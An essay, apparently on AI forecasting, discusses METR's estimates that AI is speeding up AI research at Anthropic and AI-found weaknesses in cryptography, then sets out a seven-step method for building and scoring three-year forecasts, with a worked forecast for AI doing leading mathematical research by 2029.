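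METR's estimate surprised some people who follow this question closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, his forecast was too low, like those that underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### Why progress sped up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but calls this very uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

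In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This seems hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, but Cotra, who works at METR and didn't take part in the assessment, shows that the two figures could both be right:

- Computing power also drives AI progress, so for AI to improve twice as fast through software alone, software must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
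- Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing stays on its old path, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. This brings her estimate to about 10 times.

Cotra's estimate also suggests that mathematics isn't the main cause of the speedup. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI must have cut at least 90% of the time their work used to take. If proofs and algorithm design were 20% of that time, most of the savings must have come from other work. The employee who tried more ideas was describing help with programming. METR's assessment is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but it provides little evidence about whether proving theorems contributes.

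Tadepalli thinks METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up is too high. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments, and he estimates that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but computing for experiments is a separate input. By a simple calculation, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast if its share was 80%, and less than 1.5 times as fast if its share was below half. Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but outsiders can't settle it without knowing how much computing Anthropic's researchers used.

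The blogger nostalgebraist, in a collection of short posts titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. If the 2025 rise came from AI doing research, and added to the earlier gains from reasoning, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. But each company's progress has doubled in speed only once.

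This explanation would make the speed-up a poor guide to the next three years, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. It would also mean that mathematical ability and the pace of progress rose together because reasoning training increased both. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence for that, so outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement.

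### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold. It said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's two ways to meet the threshold. One is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to doing this. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in a single year, measured at the pace before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress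 up further if it continues. The November decision was based on the second way.

Anthropic had been close to this line for months. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private version of the August report, METR calculated one estimate as 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's own estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

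A safety threshold that a company can meet by expecting a speed-up makes sense, because benchmark scores reveal a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. It is less useful to outside forecasters, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when. The statement shows that people with better information than the public expect AI research to speed up a lot, and Anthropic could face legal trouble if it misled investors. But companies have reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the statement should raise a forecast by less than a published measurement would.

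### Whether the speed-up will continue

Faster research now doesn't guarantee that research will keep getting faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback cycle into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed.

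He changed his mind less about the second stage, where computing power could become the bottleneck. A doubling of speed rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing, but experiments could still hold up research later. If AI let a team prepare ten times as many experiments with the same number of chips, the team could at first choose the most promising ones, but eventually good ideas would have to wait for a free chip.

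METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra's extrapolation depends on a speed-up that began only about a year ago and has several possible causes.

Research also requires judgement, which AI has been slower to acquire. METR tested this in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

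In mathematics, models are much better at proving theorems than at choosing questions. They have the same weakness in AI research, where it may do more harm because a bad choice of direction can waste months of computing.

Forecasts of mathematical ability also depend on whether the speed-up lasts. If progress stays twice as fast as it was before October 2025, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years at the old pace. At 1.3 times the old pace, they will bring just under four years' worth, and at three times, nine years' worth. A forecaster who starts from the results of 2026 shouldn't double the recent rate again, because those results already reflect some of the speed-up.

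### Weaknesses in encryption

AI that is very good at mathematics can have large consequences without speeding up AI research. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and say that newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat…* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

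Cryptography is unusually vulnerable to advances in AI's mathematical ability. Nobody has proved that the encryption in common use is secure, and people trust it largely because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. As with the Riemann hypothesis, those failures may be a poor guide to what AI can do.

None of the bottlenecks in AI research would have prevented these discoveries. People can pose the search for a cryptographic weakness as a definite mathematical question, and an attack matters even if it makes nothing else more efficient. Both companies now plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Other organizations that have to replace their encryption may need years, so a three-year forecast of AI's ability to solve open problems is already useful to them, whatever they think about AGI.

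## How to build and judge a three-year forecast

A bank that has to replace its encryption needs a forecast it can act on, and so does a mathematics department admitting students who will graduate in 2030. Most earlier forecasts about AI and mathematics missed by years or decades, so they are poor examples to follow. But their mistakes are fairly specific, and guarding against each one leads to a simple procedure.

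### How the earlier forecasts compare

A forecast can go wrong because the forecaster misjudged what AI would be able to do, or because the written rules for judging the forecast measured something other than that ability. The table compares the main kinds of evidence on both counts.

| Evidence | Forecast | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about training | Szegedy, 2020: AI beats people at proving theorems by 2030 | largely true in 2026 | ability, about four years too late |
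| Benchmark trend | FrontierMath score of 88% in September 2026 | 94% | ability, slightly |
| One-year survey | FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | almost no error |
| Controlled test | after February's First Proof, public models soon solve about half of a batch | five of ten in June | almost no error |
| Partial results | after August 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis no closer | proved in November | ability |
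| Survey of AI researchers | a problem such as a Millennium problem solved in about 2054 | September 2026 | ability, 28 years too late; the question format may explain a few of them |
| 2022 tournament | 2.3% (superforecasters) and 8.6% (experts) for Olympiad gold by 2025 | gold in July 2025 | ability |
| LEAP panel, 2025 | 10% for a Millennium problem by 2027 | September 2026 | ability, and wording under Clay's rules |
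| Litt's bet | under 25% for autonomous top papers by March 2030 | conceded in August 2026 | ability, though AI had not yet met the terms |
| Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis proved in December 2059 | November 2026 | ability, 33 years too late |
| Polymarket, August 2026 | 22% for Olympiad gold in 2026 | two perfect scores in July | wording |
| Company leader | Hassabis: a Millennium problem by about July 2026 | September 2026 | ability, two months too early |

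A forecaster could have made the benchmark-trend and First Proof forecasts from the data at the time, but nobody is on record as having done so. Their methods were chosen later, with the benefit of hindsight.

The most accurate forecasts covered less than about a year and started from existing measurements. The worst ones were about unprecedented events, where forecasters had to guess the rate of progress. Hassabis's forecast is the exception, and he knew about work that outsiders couldn't see.

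### Do people generally underestimate AI?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Hassabis's estimate for a Millennium problem fits this rule.

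Todd judged his own forecasts just as strictly. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and models came within three points of it more than three years early. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed in that scenario.

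Other records suggest the opposite mistake of expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 well-known predictions. Five had come due by September, and only Yudkowsky's prediction of an Olympiad gold came true. The other four failed: Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by then, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists by 2021. *2025 in AI predictions* collects more, including David Patterson's prediction that AI able to do all jobs would arrive by the end of the following year, with "zero chance" that it would not.

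Neither collection is a fair sample. The Ledger contains the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme, while Todd relied heavily on panels, whose medians tend to be cautious. They also cover different subjects. Todd's examples are mostly benchmark scores, task lengths, revenue and theorems. The failed predictions in the Ledger are mostly about AI surpassing or replacing people across whole jobs. Todd correctly expected little effect on employment by now.

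A third record, Epoch AI's review of 421 people's forecasts for 2025, fits neither pattern neatly. The forecasts were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, too high on the software test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual), and too low on the security test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). Forecasters expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did, and public concern about technology to be three times as high as it was. The bias has also changed over time. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall.

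Todd's finding therefore holds for AI's measurable abilities since early 2025, especially in mathematics, but it doesn't justify raising every forecast about AI. Someone forecasting whether AI will prove a given kind of theorem should probably assign a higher probability than feels natural. Raising Musk's or Hinton's forecast in the same way would have made it worse.

### Hinton and the radiologists

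Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Inside Story's longer quotation includes his hedge that "it might be ten years", a period that ended in 2026.

The economist Gans, who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about a task, reading scans, from his advice about a profession. The prediction about the task had not come true by 2021. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such models were usually built for one question about one kind of image, and their performance could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a different hospital.

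The ten-year version of Hinton's forecast looks better. *RADAR*, a system that recognizes 146 kinds of finding in abdominal scans, can match human experts, according to its developers. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI read the mammograms first. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that radiologists had 44% fewer examinations to read and found 29% more cancers. AI still can't read every kind of scan unaided, so Hinton was partly right about the task and about five years too early.

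He was wrong about the profession. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

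Reading scans is also only part of the job, taking up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. If AI made that part instant, each radiologist could handle 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so growing demand would have used up nearly half of the gain. One reader of Works in Progress objected that 36% is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted meals and teaching as part of the working day. At 60%, each radiologist could handle 2.5 times as many cases, and demand would have had to grow much faster to keep everyone employed.

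Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Ledger's grade was based on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. Hinton never quite predicted that, although he implied it by telling people to stop training radiologists. He misjudged AI's ability, but his worse error was treating a forecast about a task as a forecast about a profession.

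Radiology is a poor reference case for theorem proving, because a proof that is valid at one university is valid at every other and doesn't need insurance coverage. It is a much better reference case for outcomes that depend on people's decisions, such as how many mathematicians universities employ or whether a panel accepts AI's work.

### Seven steps

Each step below would have prevented at least one of these failures.

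1. Name the threshold and write the rules that decide it. Many LEAP panelists seem to have forecast a proof when the rules required recognition by the Clay Institute. When one question can't capture a vague idea, several overlapping ones can, at some extra cost, as Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, explains. LEAP could have asked separately about a proof that Lean accepts, publication in a journal and recognition by Clay.

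2. State who pays, how much they may spend and what help people may give. Litt and Besiroglu set a cost limit without saying whether it covered failed attempts, which could easily have led to a dispute.

3. List the trends behind the forecast and say where each could break. Forecasters who saw models approaching a ceiling on FrontierMath could have asked how many of its problems were faulty.

4. Choose a base rate and defend it. In summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. This was close to the rate of 4% a year for mathematicians working without AI. A forecaster who had to explain in writing why that rate still applied, after an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, would have struggled.

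5. Give probabilities for several dates. Nobody can score a forecast like Dahlgren's, that models "might" prove new theorems. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better in spring 2026, when the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with an even chance is therefore around 2057, and anyone who quotes "2050" without the condition is about seven years out.

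6. Write down which observations would change the forecast, and by how much. Manifold's traders were slow to react when Litt, who was judging his own bet, said that he expected to lose it. A trader who had listed "the judge changes his mind" beforehand would have moved at once.

7. Forecast AGI separately. Between 2022 and 2023 the date by which Grace and colleagues' respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved by one year on average. Someone who had tied a mathematics forecast to AGI would have changed it by years for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Definitions of AGI shift too. The Forecasting Research Institute's article defines it in the text as outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, and in a footnote as outperforming the best human.

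A separate forecast for AGI, conditional on progress in mathematics, does not imply that this progress would cause AGI. In Alexander's example, a bad economy can lead voters to change the government and then persist under the new one, so a forecast that links the new government to a bad economy doesn't show that the government caused it.

### A forecast for December 2029

The hardest threshold is still open, so it makes a good trial of the procedure. By the end of 2029, will an AI system choose its own questions and produce work that a panel ranks with the year's best across most fields of mathematics? Here is one way to write the rules:

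- The organizers list ten fields by the end of January 2027. The same AI system has to succeed in at least six.
- In each field, the system gets the name of the field and access to the literature. It gets no question, no list of open problems and no mathematical guidance.
- Anyone may pay, up to $10 million per field, including failed attempts.
- The system itself picks one paper per field and submits it by 31 December 2029.
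- Five specialists rank that paper against the 20 best papers of 2029 by people, as nominated by journal editors. The specialists don't know who wrote which, and they judge the question, the ideas and the explanation as well as the theorem.
- The system succeeds in a field if its median rank is in the top ten.
- The panels report by the end of 2030, and their verdict is final.

The budget for one field is probably more than OpenAI spent on its whole October release, so it should rarely decide the outcome. The deadline for the panels avoids a delay like Clay's. It is important that the system chooses its own submission, because if a company generated 1,000 papers and its mathematicians picked the best, people would supply the judgement that the question is meant to test.

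The competition will improve too. By 2029 most of the best papers by people will probably involve AI, and an expert working with a system should usually do better than the system alone. The answer can therefore be "yes" only if expert guidance adds very little. Following the first step, the organizers could add an easier companion question that compares the system's work with the best papers of 2025.

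The existing trends are strong. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, expected the recent progress to continue for at least another year and wrote on the premise that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to uncover much interesting mathematics in the near future, but say it isn't clear how far the trend will go. Nearly all the evidence for these views comes from questions that people posed. There is no trend to extrapolate for choosing questions or building theories, because no AI discovery has clearly passed the Birch Test.

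Hilton's estimate that most jobs would lag mathematics by two to five years or more is a good starting point for the base rate because those jobs, like the ability being forecast, lack a definite test. AI went from useful assistant to disproving a famous conjecture in about seven months, which makes three years look generous, but both of those thresholds involved proofs, which computers or experts can check. Counting from September 2026, the two-to-five-year window runs from September 2028 to September 2031. If every date in it is equally likely, the chance of success by December 2029 is 42%. Allowing a 20% chance that the lag is longer reduces this to about a third.

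*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* gives a later date, calling vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, or roughly 2029 to 2033. This estimate does not account for AI that speeds up AI research.

The forecast itself needs three guesses:

- There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2029 some AI system can do work of this quality, including choosing the question, in at least one field.
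- If so, there is a 65% chance that it can do so in at least six of the ten.
- If it can, there is a 75% chance that someone runs the test and the panels rank the work accordingly.

The first two guesses multiply to 39%. This is a little above the one-third that Hilton's lag gives, because AI research has sped up and companies that have run out of famous conjectures have a reason to try theories next. All three guesses multiply to 29%, or about 30%. A sceptic who used 35%, 50% and 60% would get about 10%, and an optimist who used 80%, 80% and 85% would get about 54%. Reasonable forecasts therefore range from 10% to 55%, and most of the spread comes from the first guess.

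With the third guess, mathematics starts to resemble radiology. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide what happens to their subject instead of waiting to see, and Aaronson introduces the essay as one about a last stronghold, people's power to decide which mathematics is interesting. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, write that judging the value of a result has to "remain human". Specialists who hold such views might refuse to take part in the test, or might mark down a paper whose question no person would have asked. Hiding the authors' names would help only if AI's writing were no longer recognizable. A company might also see no benefit in paying for the test.

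Applying the same 75% at every date gives the following distribution.

| By the end of | AI has the ability in most fields | The panels confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 6% |
| 2028 | 20% | 15% |
| 2029 | 40% | 30% |
| 2031 | 60% | 45% |
| 2034 | 75% | 56% |

The later rows assume that someone repeats the test each year. They are less reliable because they depend on how long the recent pace lasts.

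### What would change it

For each observation, the forecaster guesses how likely it is to occur by the end of 2027 if the 2029 answer is yes, and how likely if the answer is no. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update the initial forecast of 30%.

| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if yes | Chance if no | New forecast if it happens | New forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
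| An AI conjecture clearly passes the Birch Test | 70% | 25% | 55% | 15% |
| At least 20 papers by outside mathematicians use a concept that AI invented | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Experts prefer AI's explanations of new proofs to people's in a blind test | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| AI progress falls back to its pace before October 2025 | 10% | 30% | 13% | 36% |

The forecaster can't apply all four updates as if they were independent, because the same improvement in models could cause the first three.

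An AI proof of another famous theorem would hardly change the forecast. If AI is 95% likely to produce one by the end of 2027 when the answer to the forecast question is yes, and 90% likely when it is no, a new proof raises a 30% forecast only to 31%. Choosing observations in advance helps because, without the list, a forecaster would probably react most to whichever result got the most attention, and in 2026 that was nearly always a proof.

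The table also lets the forecaster score some predictions before 2030. The guesses imply chances of 39%, 32%, 59% and 24% for the four observations, so the forecaster will have four Brier scores by the start of 2028. The main forecast will produce only one, either 0.49 or 0.09.

None of these numbers depends on AGI. A forecaster who accepts both this distribution and the expert panel's 20% for AGI by 2039 has to believe that AI could rival leading mathematicians a decade or more before it can do most other professional work. That is possible, but the experts answered before the results of summer 2026, and many would probably choose earlier dates now. If the panels say yes in 2029, the earlier Bayesian calculation about theory building roughly indicates how far to raise the forecast for AGI.

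### Questions for someone else's forecast

- What exactly has to happen, who decides whether it has, and how long may they take?
- Would the answer change if an expert steered the system, or if the budget were ten times as large?
- Is the forecast about what AI will be able to do, or about what people will do in response?
- Which trend does it extend, and what could stop that trend?
- Does the base rate come from people's attempts or from AI's?
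- What probability does the forecaster give for one year earlier and for five years later?
- Which event in the next 12 months would change the number, and by how much?
- How did this person's other forecasts turn out, including the ones nobody quotes?
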